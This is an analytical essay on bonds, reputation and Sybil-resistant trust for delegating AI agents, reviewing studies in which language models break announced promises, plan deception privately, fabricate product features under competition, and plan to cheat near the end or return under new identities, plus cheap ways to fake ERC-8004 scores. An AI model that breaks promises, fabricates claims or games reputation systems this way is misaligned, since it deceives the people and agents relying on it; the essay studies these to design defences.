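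That works when A is deciding whether to hire B again, because A needs only its own opinion, but paying out a bond requires a single verdict. Suppose B buys computing for $495 before midnight, and the provider adds $30 of tax the next morning. A could reasonably say that B spent $525 and broke the limit, while B's operator could reasonably say that the purchase was within it. By Bergstra and Burgess's test, B hasn't broken its promise, but someone must still decide what happens to the $2,000. The parties would need to agree beforehand whether the limit includes tax, whose records count, and who rules on anything they forgot.

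Neither party should be that judge. If A receives the bond when it declares a breach, it can gain $2,000 by making a false accusation. B's operator has an incentive to deny a real breach. The provider has good records but may profit from overspending. The shared marketplace is a more natural judge under what Reid and colleagues call federated governance. On the open internet, A and B would have to appoint a judge before starting.

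*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) proposes "delegation contracts", which a delegating agent attaches to tasks. Despite their name, these contracts are far from binding. In Prakash's example, the task is to summarise a quarterly report in at most 300 words, including the revenue figures, using no more than 6,000 tokens (the units of text by which model providers charge) and five cents. The contract also sets a deadline and limits how many times agents may pass the task on.

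The contract is an optional field, and an agent that doesn't recognise it carries out the task as usual. The delegating agent checks the deadline and budget only when the result comes back. If the summary used 8,200 tokens, the software can reject it as a violation, but the tokens have already been used. An agent can also under-report its usage. The success criteria are free text that software can't reliably check, and nothing enforces the limit on delegating the task further.

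Prakash acknowledges these weaknesses and presents the contracts as a way to express intent and support audits. In Burgess's terms they are closer to impositions than to contracts, since the receiving agent need not accept anything and forfeits nothing. The contracts can still prevent misunderstandings with almost no delay, because the check takes less than a millionth of a second. But tying payment to that check without an independent judge would be risky, because the delegating agent keeps the output even after rejecting it. It could claim a violation, refuse to pay and still use the summary.

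### Two experiments on broken promises

Two experiments from 2026 tested what language models do when they can break a promise without penalty. In April, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) reported results for nine models in six games. The researchers told each model the rules, its own public announcement and those of the other players, then asked for its move. Each game lasted one round, so players could not punish a broken promise later. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

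The researchers assigned these announcements to the models so that every model would face the same choices. This makes the comparison fair, but many models received an announcement they would never have made themselves. In one game, each player has five tokens and can put any number into a shared pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. A player always earns most by contributing nothing. GPT-5 broke its assigned announcement in 83% of these scenarios. A model that ignored the announcements and never contributed would break them at the same rate, because five of the six possible announcements are for one token or more.

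Many of the broken promises were also harmless. In a fishing game, three players share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. If the model has said it will catch two fish and the others have said four each, keeping its promise leaves everyone with nothing. Catching one fish instead saves the lake, but Shi and colleagues count it as a lie. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense. The second rate is more relevant to misuse.

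The paper's claim that most promise-breaking happens without stated awareness is only just true. When a judge model reviewed the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, it found that about half of the explanations never mentioned the announcement, and another 4% mentioned it without acknowledging any departure from it. The two smallest GPT-5 models account for much of this. GPT-5-mini's explanations omitted the announcement in 83% of cases, compared with 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", so an omission is weak evidence that the model had not considered its promise. The records are not entirely reliable either. In one published example, the recorded catch is five fish, but the reasoning concludes in favour of catching none, as announced.

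*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) let the models write their own announcements. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, and played the same six games in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its move. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

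Bergstra and Burgess define deception as a public promise combined with an incompatible private intention. The agents' private plans let the researchers look for this combination. Across the groups in which all five agents used the same model, about 79% of broken announcements already differed from the agent's plan when it made them. There were exceptions, such as a game in which one player must volunteer or everyone suffers, where only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements differed from its plan. A written plan may not reflect what drives a model's choice, and the prompt may have encouraged deception by asking the agent separately for its plan and its announcement.

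The finding of planned deception may be consistent with the silence in the earlier experiment, because a model can easily overlook an announcement that someone else wrote for it, whereas here each agent had just written its own.

No model was consistently honest or dishonest, as the share of broken announcements in three of the games shows:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
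|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| Volunteering | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Joint project rewarded by the lowest effort | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

The joint project is the clearest case of aligned interests, since extra effort is wasted unless everyone makes it. Claude did what it announced all 1,000 times and earned the maximum in every round. The other two models broke fewer promises as the rounds went on, and GPT-5.2's rate of broken promises fell from 57% to 11%. This fits the theory that cheap talk works when nobody gains by lying.

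The restaurant game shows why the number of broken promises can mislead. Five diners split the bill equally. Each ends up $3 ahead if all order the cheap dish and $2 ahead if all order the expensive one. A single diner who orders the expensive dish while the rest order the cheap one gains $6.80. Claude's agents broke every promise in the first round and far fewer afterwards, because they had mostly stopped promising to order the cheap dish. They continued to earn $2 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so they broke nearly every promise and left everyone better off. An agent can keep a perfect record by promising very little, so for delegated work, A should look at what B promised as well as how often B kept its word.

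The experiment also mixed models in the same group. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned $0.82 a round in the restaurant game, while the others earned $2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 and they earned $2.62 each. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama relied on the other agents' announcements, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as cheap talk. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why, when two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned $4.38 each and the GPT-5.2 agents about $1.53.

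Even so, A shouldn't assume that its model and B's treat a declaration the same way. One could treat "I will stay under $500" as a firm commitment and the other as an opening position. The parties can reduce this risk by stating in the promise whether it is binding and what happens if B breaks it, though neither experiment tried this.

### How far the games apply to delegated work

*When Agents Lie* warns, with good reason, against using its rates as estimates for deployed systems. The prompts in both experiments told the model to maximise its own payout. An agent buying computing for a principal normally has instructions to serve that principal, and the promise is part of the job. The games also gave the model no employer, no customer and nothing to lose.

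The experiments are a closer match for an agent whose operator has told it to maximise commission. Its goal conflicts with its promise, and it may face no penalty for breaking that promise. The experiments suggest that a declaration deserves little weight when a model in that position can break it without penalty, though they can't show how often the model would cheat.

In the games, the model was also free to choose any move after its announcement, whereas Windley wants B's promises to describe limits that B's software already enforces, so a purchase over $500 fails whatever the model has planned. The promise OpenClaw's agent made to Summer Yue was more like the announcements in the games, because no software limit enforced it.

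Neither experiment attached a penalty to breaking a promise, so they provide no evidence on whether models respond to bonds. A useful test would give agents real purchasing tasks, pay some of their operators a commission, and vary the size of the bond and the chance of detection. A bond could still work even if the models ignored it, because operators could protect their money by installing a limit that the models can't override.

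## Reputation and when it keeps agents honest

If agent B has posted no bond, its operator mainly risks losing future business by breaking a promise. How much business the operator loses depends on B's reputation.

Reputation provides information, which helps agent A choose between B and its competitors, and discipline, which deters misconduct by B's operator through the threat of losing customers. It can provide either without the other. Suppose B has a bug that makes it misread one invoice in ten, and its operator can't fix it. A can learn from B's record that it should check the invoices, but losing customers won't make B read any better. Now suppose every agent on offer runs the same model and is equally able to do the work. A learns nothing about skill from their records, but the prospect of a bad record may still keep their operators from cheating.

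A good reputation is only evidence of what an agent is likely to do, although people sometimes treat it as permission. An agent's credentials specify what it may do, so B can have an excellent record and still have no authority to spend A's money.

### Private memory and shared scores

In Windley's proposal, A remembers only its own dealings with B. A knows exactly what B promised and what happened, and strangers can't mislead it with fake ratings. But B's operator has less to lose by cheating. If A provides a tenth of B's income, cheating A risks only that tenth.

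A shared score puts all of B's business at risk only if customers report what happened, and they may not. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, note that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback, apparently because users feared getting some in return. A shared score also combines the judgments of people with different standards, who may disagree about whether B kept the same promise.

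### From a record to an estimate

Suppose B has kept 18 of its 20 promises, while a newer agent has kept both of the two it has made. To compare them, A can assume that each agent has some fixed chance of keeping a promise, and that before seeing any record, every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. After an agent has kept k promises out of n, the estimated chance that it keeps the next one is

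(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This gives 19/22, or 0.86, for B and 3/4, or 0.75, for the newer agent. The perfect record scores lower because it is so short. On the same assumptions, there is a one in eight chance that the newer agent keeps fewer than half its promises in the long run, compared with about one in 9,000 for B. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) therefore tracks both an agent's score and the maturity of the record behind it.

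The estimate assumes that all promises are alike, and they rarely are. If B's 20 jobs were worth $10 each, its operator could have gained only a few dollars by cheating on any of them. An operator that intended to steal the first $500 it received would have kept the small promises too, so B's record on 20 small jobs is weak evidence of how it would handle a large one. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can also inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed references, each for a particular skill, such as translating legal documents. That would help A judge B's competence, but A would also need to know how much money was at stake in each job.

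The formula also gives old conduct as much weight as new. If B keeps 200 promises and then breaks ten in a row, its estimate is still 0.95. If A counted only the last 20 promises, it would be 0.50. Recent conduct should count for more with AI agents because an operator can replace the underlying model overnight, after which most of the record describes software that no longer runs. But counting only recent promises also lets a dishonest operator recover its reputation sooner.

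### How much cheating reputation can deter

The discipline that reputation provides is also possible to calculate. Suppose B's operator earns π per period from honest work and can gain an extra g by cheating once. If it cheats, word gets around. The operator then pays κ for a new identity and earns nothing for T periods, until that identity attracts customers. Let δ be the discount factor, which is how much a dollar received one period from now is worth today. The lost income is worth

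δπ + δ²π + … + δ^T π = δπ(1 − δ^T) / (1 − δ)

so honesty pays when

g ≤ κ + δπ(1 − δ^T) / (1 − δ)

If the operator earns $10 per period, a new identity costs $1 and δ is 0.95, the largest gain that reputation can deter depends heavily on T:

| Periods without income | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1 |
| 1 | $10.50 |
| 5 | $44 |
| 20 | $123 |
| Forever | $191 |

(An operator that could never earn again wouldn't bother to buy a new identity, so the last figure is really $190.)

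Even permanent exclusion would not stop this operator from stealing A's $500. Permanent exclusion would deter the theft only if the operator were earning at least $26 per period, and a five-period exclusion only if it were earning at least $116.

These figures assume that customers always find out about breaches. If they discover only half of them, every figure in the table halves. Private memory weakens the deterrent further. If A provides $1 of B's $10 and is the only customer to learn of the breach, the income at risk is worth $19, even if A never hires B again. An operator that intends to leave the market next week has almost no future income to lose, however good its score.

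### Cheap pseudonyms

The first row of the table describes a market where anyone can return immediately under a new name. Friedman and Resnick proved that such a market cannot solve the problem without putting honest newcomers at some disadvantage.

In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheaters earn nothing. Some players leave after every round and new ones replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but taking a new name is free, so nobody can tell a real newcomer from a cheater who has just changed names.

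If names were permanent, a mild rule would be enough to sustain cooperation. Players would cheat anyone who had broken the rule in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else, including newcomers. As long as players stayed for two or more rounds on average, nobody would gain by breaking the rule. This fails when players can change names freely, because a player can cheat, take a new name and be treated as a newcomer. A harsher rule, under which everyone cheats forever once anyone has cheated, restores cooperation in theory, but a single malicious player or accidental mistake would end cooperation throughout the market.

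A sturdier solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players until they have a record of their own. A cheat who changes names has to start over. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces much more cooperation. When names are easy to replace, even honest newcomers therefore face distrust.

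Dues work by raising T. In the example above, five periods of unpaid work would raise the largest deterred gain from $1 to $44, but would also cost an honest newcomer about $45 out of a lifetime income worth $200 today. An entry fee of $44 would deter gains of the same size by raising κ. Someone receives the fee, so it isn't wasted, but it keeps out anyone who expects to earn less than that, such as the operator of a specialised agent with few customers.

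Friedman and Resnick prefer a third option, a certificate that gives each person one pseudonym per market. The pseudonym doesn't reveal who the person is, but the issuer guarantees that nobody gets a second one in the same market. For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the operator, because one operator can create thousands of agents.

Letting agents delete bad entries from their records is as harmful as letting them change names. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) analyses a seller that is known to be opportunistic and can easily erase its records. In every equilibrium, the seller always behaves as badly as it can, because it can cheat, erase the entry and keep the rest of its reputation. This is a problem for portfolios of signed references, since an agent that carries its own references can leave out the bad ones.

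### When a better reputation is more tempting

The calculation so far has treated B's income and possible gain from cheating as fixed, but a better reputation increases both. It brings B more and larger jobs, so B's operator has more to lose by cheating but could also steal more. Gatta and colleagues work out which effect is stronger.

In their numerical examples, an agent earns a 6% fee on the money it handles and could steal 70% of that money. If agent B handles $500 per period, its operator can earn $30 per period honestly or steal $350 once. With a discount factor of 0.95, $30 per period forever is worth $600 today, so honesty is better by $250. With a discount factor of 0.90, it is worth only $300, so theft is better by $50.

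Suppose B's reputation now improves and its business doubles. The patient operator's advantage from honesty grows to $500, but the impatient operator's advantage from theft grows to $100. If θ is the share an agent could steal and f is its fee, a better reputation makes theft more tempting when

θ(1 − δ) > f

This comparison leaves out the cost of a new identity and what the operator would earn under it. In the model, neither depends on the size of the old business, so both matter less as the business grows. A $1 or even a $100 charge for a new identity may restrain a small agent, but it would do little to restrain one that handles thousands of dollars.

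The formula applies to reputations that change very slowly. When reputations change faster, Gatta and colleagues find that temptation can rise with reputation over some ranges and fall over others. They have no data from real markets, and their model assumes an agent that plans far ahead. The basic point doesn't depend on these details, because customers who send more money to trusted agents give those agents more to steal.

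In the model, leaving a dishonest agent with its old name can also be a mild punishment. After 200 kept promises, one theft lowers B's estimate only from 0.995 to 0.990. The agent keeps much of its reputation, so theft is more attractive than it would be if B's estimate started again from nothing.

Reputation can affect agents' effort as well as their honesty. In the model, agents that never steal put in less effort as their score rises, because raising it further brings in less new business. They also put in more effort as their record builds up, because a good score attracts more customers when more evidence supports it.

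### Authority that grows with trust

Tomašev and colleagues propose "graduated authority", under which little-trusted agents face mandatory oversight and caps on transaction values, while those with high reputations work with minimal intervention.

Relying on reputation is a reasonable way to manage accidents. If agent B has completed many purchases for A without misreading a price, it will probably read the next one correctly, as long as the next purchase is similar. A can then save time by checking B less, and can let B do more.

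The same policy can backfire when the risk is fraud. Suppose A gives B a cap of $10 and doubles it after every successful job, while B's fee stays at $10 per job. After five jobs, B has an estimate of 0.86 and a cap of $320. Even permanent exclusion for theft would cost B's operator only about $191, so a dishonest operator can profit by behaving well for five jobs and stealing on the sixth. Reduced oversight makes this worse, because it lowers the chance of discovery as the amount at stake rises.

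The difficulty comes from treating B's score as a deterrent. The score indicates how reliable B was on past jobs, but a safe cap depends on what B's operator would lose by cheating on the next one. A could use the score to decide how often to check small jobs, and set the cap according to B's expected future income. For larger amounts, A would need a bond or a limit outside B's control.

Tomašev and colleagues also want an automatic circuit breaker that cancels an agent's permissions when its score suddenly drops. This would interrupt a series of small thefts but would not prevent a single large one, because the score drops only after the money is gone.

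### Do language models respond to reputation?

Reputation can keep an agent honest only if customers stop buying from cheats, and someone notices the lost business and changes the agent's behaviour. Three experiments from 2026 tested whether language models do these things.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran simulated markets in which four GPT-5.1 agents sold a service to four others. As in a car repair shop, the seller knew whether the customer's problem was big or small, but the customer didn't. A seller could apply the cheap treatment to a big problem, leaving it unsolved, and still charge the higher price. Each market ran for 16 rounds. In some markets, customers could recognise each seller and remember their own dealings with it, but they had no shared score.

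Sellers instructed to maximise their own payoff almost always intended to cheat, whether or not customers could recognise them. Customers still kept coming back once prices were low enough. They earned a total of $55 over the 16 rounds when they could recognise these sellers and $160 when they couldn't; they would have earned $102 by staying out of the market. When the sellers were given no objective, the pattern reversed, and customers earned $184 with recognisable sellers and $103 with anonymous ones. Customers' private memory of sellers therefore had no consistent benefit. Erlei and Meub explain that customers paid attention to prices rather than to the sellers' incentives, and so never punished fraud. Telling the sellers to care about fairness or the total payoff reduced cheating far more than making them recognisable did.

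A shared rating also failed to prevent cheating in an experiment reported in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o sellers earned $4 from an honest high-quality product, $1 from an honest low-quality one and $6 from a low-quality product that they advertised as high-quality. When the researchers asked about their plans, all the sellers said they would cheat near the end, when a bad rating would no longer matter, and 63% said they planned to return under a new identity. The discipline condition predicts both weaknesses. Lei and colleagues also cite a study of eBay in which human sellers behaved worse before leaving, with negative feedback rising by 44%.

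With ratings alone, an average of 45.8 of the 357 sales per run were counterfeit. When sellers could also back a listing with an $8 bond, the average fell to 14.0 of 462. But each setup was run only five times, and the number of counterfeit sales with ratings alone varied widely between runs. In further runs, where sellers could message one another and faced financial pressure, there were fewer than ten counterfeit sales on average with ratings alone. The experiment is better evidence that models can find the weaknesses in a rating system than of how often they would exploit them.

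### A penalty built on complaints

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a marketplace could discipline its sellers when it can't check their claims. Language models wrote listings for real products from brand catalogues, competing with rivals that sold much the same products. The researchers showed each model only some of a product's true features and counted any feature the model added as a fabrication if it wasn't in the product's full record.

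Under competitive pressure, between 63% and 80% of the added features were fabrications, depending on the model, even though the prompt included an instruction to be honest. The researchers tried six versions of the instruction, including a strict command, an ethical appeal and a checklist. Only a warning about the reputation penalty helped much, and only for two of the four models, which still fabricated 43% and 48% of their additions. In some tests the prompt also pushed the model to win at all costs, so these rates don't represent an ordinary shop assistant. All four models date from 2024 and 2025.

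The simulated marketplace sees only complaints, which are unreliable in both directions. Some misled buyers never complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for these conditions. After each round, a seller's rating r, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the seller's complaint rate, c sets the strength of the penalty, and τ is a threshold below which complaints don't count. In the main simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and the threshold is 7.5%, so honest sellers normally lose nothing. The term λr makes the penalty harsher for highly rated sellers, because buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely and the same lie produces fewer complaints. With λ at 3.6, the penalty for an excess complaint is 4.6 times as large for a top-rated seller as for one with a rating of zero.

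Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty without a threshold and 96% under a rule based on the (k + 1) / (n + 2) estimate. The new rule also had the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models.

The penalty protected buyers partly by sending fewer of them to low-rated sellers, which is how reputation works as information. Using the penalty to discipline sellers was much harder. When the researchers imposed it without helping the models interpret it, the models lost sales but kept fabricating at almost the same rate.

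Their behaviour changed only when the software added a short note after each round in which a seller's rating had fallen. The note told the model to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them, but didn't mention honesty. The models started fabricating again once their ratings recovered, but fabrication stayed down when the software kept the lesson in the model's context for the rest of the run. Compared with sellers that received an unrelated note and no penalty, the fabrication rate fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two worst models and by 17 and 34 points for the others.

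Simply explaining in the prompt that fabrication lowers ratings and sales was much less effective. The models often wrote that they should correct themselves, but still fabricated about half of their additions.

Yang and colleagues argue that the models' restraint is self-interested, and that they lie when lying carries no penalty and stop when it loses them sales. Their evidence doesn't fully support this. They report that a version of the note shown in every round made models more honest even where lying carried no penalty, so the wording must have some effect of its own. To separate the two effects, they would need to show the original note, at the same times, to sellers whose ratings had not fallen.

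The penalty also works only if misled buyers complain noticeably more often than satisfied ones. Otherwise, no threshold can separate liars from honest sellers. A calculating seller can also fabricate just enough to stay below the threshold, but the models did this badly when told to try. They fabricated between 47% and 77% of their additions, and their ratings collapsed.

In a real marketplace, the seller's operator would decide whether to add such a note. An operator that loses sales because its model fabricates information has good reason to add the note or replace the model, but one that plans to abandon the account next month does not.

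## Faked and discarded reputations

The threat of losing business restrains agent B's operator only if B's record is accurate and stays attached to B. An operator can get around a reputation system in four main ways, and a defence against one may not stop the others.

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that registers many identities and has them vouch for one another, so that the agent looks like a popular supplier with independent customers. The fake praise makes a real customer's warning easy to miss.

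In an identity reset, also called whitewashing, an operator drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one.

An operator can also build a good record on easy jobs and then cheat on a large one. Among the sellers Lei and colleagues tested, 23.2% showed an intention to exploit differences in value between sales, and 16.2% to exploit the delay before a bad rating takes effect.

Finally, an operator can buy an identity that somebody else has built up.

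| Manipulation | Are the ratings genuine? | What the record hides |
|---|---|---|
| Sybil ratings | No | The raters are all one party |
| Identity reset | Yes, but there are few | The operator's conduct under an earlier name |
| Easy jobs, then a large theft | Yes | What the operator does when more is at stake |
| Bought identity | Yes | Somebody else earned them |

When a company sells its agent, the agent's old record is still a fair guide if the buyer also gets the model, the software and the staff who maintain it. The record is misleading if the buyer gets only the name, because it then describes a different agent.

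### A registry that anyone can join

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain and anyone can read. Registrations and ratings don't need anyone's approval. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May, and found 173,473 registered agents.

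| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

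Few of these registrations are working agents. Each one can point to a file that describes the agent and gives an address where others can reach it, but 53% of those on Ethereum never had such a file. One template describing a trading agent accounts for 49,187 registrations, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain. Even the 3% to 15% may be too high, since a file can list a service that doesn't work.

Manipulating a score is cheap because the registry's summary is a plain average and a rating can be almost any number. If an agent has n ratings that average m, one new rating v moves the average to any target t:

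v = (n + 1)t − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still add top ratings, and the median agent needed only one to score above 90. The attacker pays only the blockchain's fee for recording the rating.

The designers of ERC-8004 never meant people to rely on the plain average, which their specification warns is open to Sybil attacks. The software makes users choose which reviewers to count, so a user who counts only known reviewers can ignore the fakes. But the designers expected other services to assess the reviewers, and Xiong and colleagues found that these services don't exist yet.

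### How the researchers detected coordination

A new blockchain account needs a little money to pay its first fees, and the ledger records who sent it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to the account that first funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding traced back to the same account.

This method can wrongly link strangers, since two people who withdrew money from the same exchange might share a funder. It can also miss some blatant campaigns, because it leaves out accounts that got their first money from a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain). On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never did anything again.

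Coordinated ratings didn't always raise an agent's score. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 reviewer accounts that wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total, most of them scores of 70. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of these accounts may belong to automated testing services rather than to anyone buying praise. The Ethereum pattern looks more like deliberate promotion, since 81% of the rated agents with a valid file and a service had flagged ratings, compared with 26.4% of all rated agents.

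Reviewers can attach proof of a payment or a task to a rating, but almost none did. Ratings with a declared payment were no more trustworthy than the rest, because the registry doesn't check the declaration. On Base, 92.6% of ratings with a declared payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings with no evidence.

The percentages don't apply to registries that restrict who can register or leave ratings. A marketplace that verifies operators' identities, or accepts ratings only from paying customers, makes each fake reviewer much more expensive. It can also search for clusters of accounts with similar details and behaviour, as Reid and colleagues suggest. Xiong and colleagues limit their warning to open registries that neither require verifiable evidence nor combine ratings robustly.

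ERC-8004 also makes identities easy to sell, because each is a token that its owner can transfer. A transfer clears the agent's payment address, but the ratings stay with the agent's number. Many transfers are innocent. For example, an account associated with Nookplot, a platform that registers agents for its users, transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) records changes of owner alongside ratings, which would let researchers check whether an agent's ratings get worse after a sale.

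### One fraudster with many shops

Restricting ratings to real customers doesn't stop one operator from running many dishonest sellers. In May, *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated this with a used-car market of twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all language models. One fraudster controlled three, six or nine of the sellers. The fraudster's cars were all in poor condition and worth $5,000 each to a buyer, but the listings claimed they were in better condition. The listings were written in five different styles so that they wouldn't look related.

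Buyers could rate a seller only after buying a car from it. A seller's reputation was the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When the reputation of one of the fraudster's identities fell below 0.3, the fraudster retired that identity and opened a new one, which started at 0.8.

Buyers limited the fraudster's earnings fairly well. When the fraudster controlled three sellers, it earned less than 5% of the market's revenue. When it controlled nine, three quarters of all sellers, it earned between 10% and 17%, depending on which model the buyers used. But buyers also turned down more cars, and purchase attempts fell from about ten per round to six. Honest sellers' ratings stayed near a perfect score, while those of the fraudster's identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Karten and colleagues found that buyers did not use this gap systematically.

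Prompting buyers to compare each price, description and reputation reduced the fraudster's share by roughly 30% in the market with six fraudulent sellers. A small model trained to spot the fraud detected 92% of it, up from 88% before training. Some of that success came from caution, since the model bought from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time during training.

This fraudster never sold a good car to build up a record, which made it less dangerous than it could have been. New identities started with a score of 0.8, high enough that a reset always improved the fraudster's score. The researchers didn't test a lower starting score.

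### Trust along paths

Another defence is to judge a stranger by how its supporters connect to parties the buyer already deals with, rather than by how many supporters it has. Suppose a buying agent, A, already deals with C and D and has to choose between two strangers, H and M. H is honest, but M belongs to a fraudster who has created a thousand fake customers for it. The fraudster's only link to the honest agents is a $5 purchase that D once made from X, another of the fraudster's identities.

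| Link | Trust it can carry |
|---|---|
| A to C | $100 |
| A to D | $60 |
| C to H | $80 |
| D to H | $50 |
| D to X | $5 |
| X to each of 1,000 fake customers | $1,000 |
| Each fake customer to M | $1,000 |

A path can carry only as much trust as its smallest link. H gets $80 through C and $50 through D, or $130 in total. M's fake customers could pass on $1 million of trust, but all of it has to come through the $5 link from D to X, so M gets $5. If reputation were measured by counting supporters, M would score 1,000 and H would score 2.

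In general, the most trust that can flow from A to M equals the smallest total capacity of any set of links whose removal would cut A off from M. The fraudster can add as much as it likes behind the $5 link, but only D can increase that link's capacity. If X served D well enough to earn a $500 link, M's score would rise to $60, the limit of A's trust in D. The method therefore makes fake identities nearly useless, but an operator can still benefit from earning real trust in order to abuse it.

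A reputation calculation has to start from a particular buyer. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) cites a 2005 proof by Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman that no symmetric reputation formula can be Sybil-proof. A symmetric formula uses only the pattern of links, so a fraudster can copy the entire honest network with fake identities, and the formula can't distinguish the copy from the original. Starting from a particular buyer makes it possible to tell them apart, because that buyer knows whom it has dealt with.

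### Making fake customers pay

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a path-based ranking on 66 million payments made to online services between March and August 2026. The payments went through x402, a system that lets software pay for web services automatically. They totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

Anduin bases its recommendations on payments instead of ratings. It recommends a provider to customer A if another customer has paid both that provider and one that A already uses. A fraudster can have any number of fake customers pay its own provider, M, because the money stays in its accounts. But to connect M to A, the fake customers must also pay A's existing providers, and the fraudster doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that M's score can't exceed the amount spent this way, however many fake customers share the spending. The proof assumes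 that the fraudster controls none of A's providers and that no honest customer has paid M.

They then calculated the cost of an attack on 813 buyers who had spent a combined $41,331. Ranking first for all of them would cost the fraudster $8,259, or 20% of what the buyers had spent. Against a common method that only counts shared customers, the same attack would cost $358. The two methods predicted about equally well which new provider a buyer would choose next, ranking it first for 22.8% and 23.2% of buyers.

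Smaller attacks are much cheaper. Ranking first for the largest buyer alone, who had spent $12,612, would cost $291. Getting into the top 25 for all 813 buyers would cost $554. The fraudster might also recover some of this money by using or reselling the services its fake customers buy.

Payments are also a weak sign of satisfaction. About half of all customer-provider pairs had only one payment between them, and a single payment doesn't show whether the customer was pleased or cheated.

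*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses paths to limit the payments themselves. A payment goes through only if the links from buyer to seller have enough spare capacity. The payment then reserves that capacity until the buyer gives feedback. Good feedback frees the capacity and adds a direct link the size of the payment, while bad feedback destroys the capacity. In the example above, A could never have more than $5 at risk with M.

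The total money at risk in the market can't exceed the total capacity of the links from honest agents to dishonest ones. It stayed within this limit in simulations with up to 10,000 fake identities. Under two policies that added up positive feedback, the money at risk grew in proportion to the number of fake identities.

AgentValve limits the amount at risk at any one time, not the total that a fraudster can steal. If a cheated buyer doesn't report the fraud before the deadline, the capacity becomes available again and M can take another $5. Good behaviour also raises the limit. For example, ten satisfied customers who each paid $50 add $500 of links that the seller could later abuse.

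Dishonest buyers can make false complaints, which destroy capacity that honest agents need. Zhang and colleagues limit this harm by making such buyers pay honest sellers first. If paths can have at most six links, each dollar they pay lets them destroy at most five dollars of capacity between honest agents.

### Good at one job, hired for another

A record of easy jobs can mislead even if nobody fakes a rating, because the jobs may have required a different skill. *AgentReputation* (2026), a proposed reputation system, therefore does not count an agent's success at debugging as evidence that it can audit software for security.

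Xia and Wang measured how much separate records help, using published results from 14 agents on 168 tasks in seven apps. Choosing the best agent for each app gave a success rate of 54.2%, compared with 48.8% for the best single agent. On a harder set of tasks, the gain almost disappeared.

Separate records are also short, so a system may fill the gaps with results from related skills. Suppose an agent has done n₁ phone tasks with an average score of s₁, and n₂ note-taking tasks with an average score of s₂. If each note-taking task counts for a fraction β of a phone task, the agent's estimated score on phone tasks is

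(n₁s₁ + βn₂s₂) / (n₁ + βn₂)

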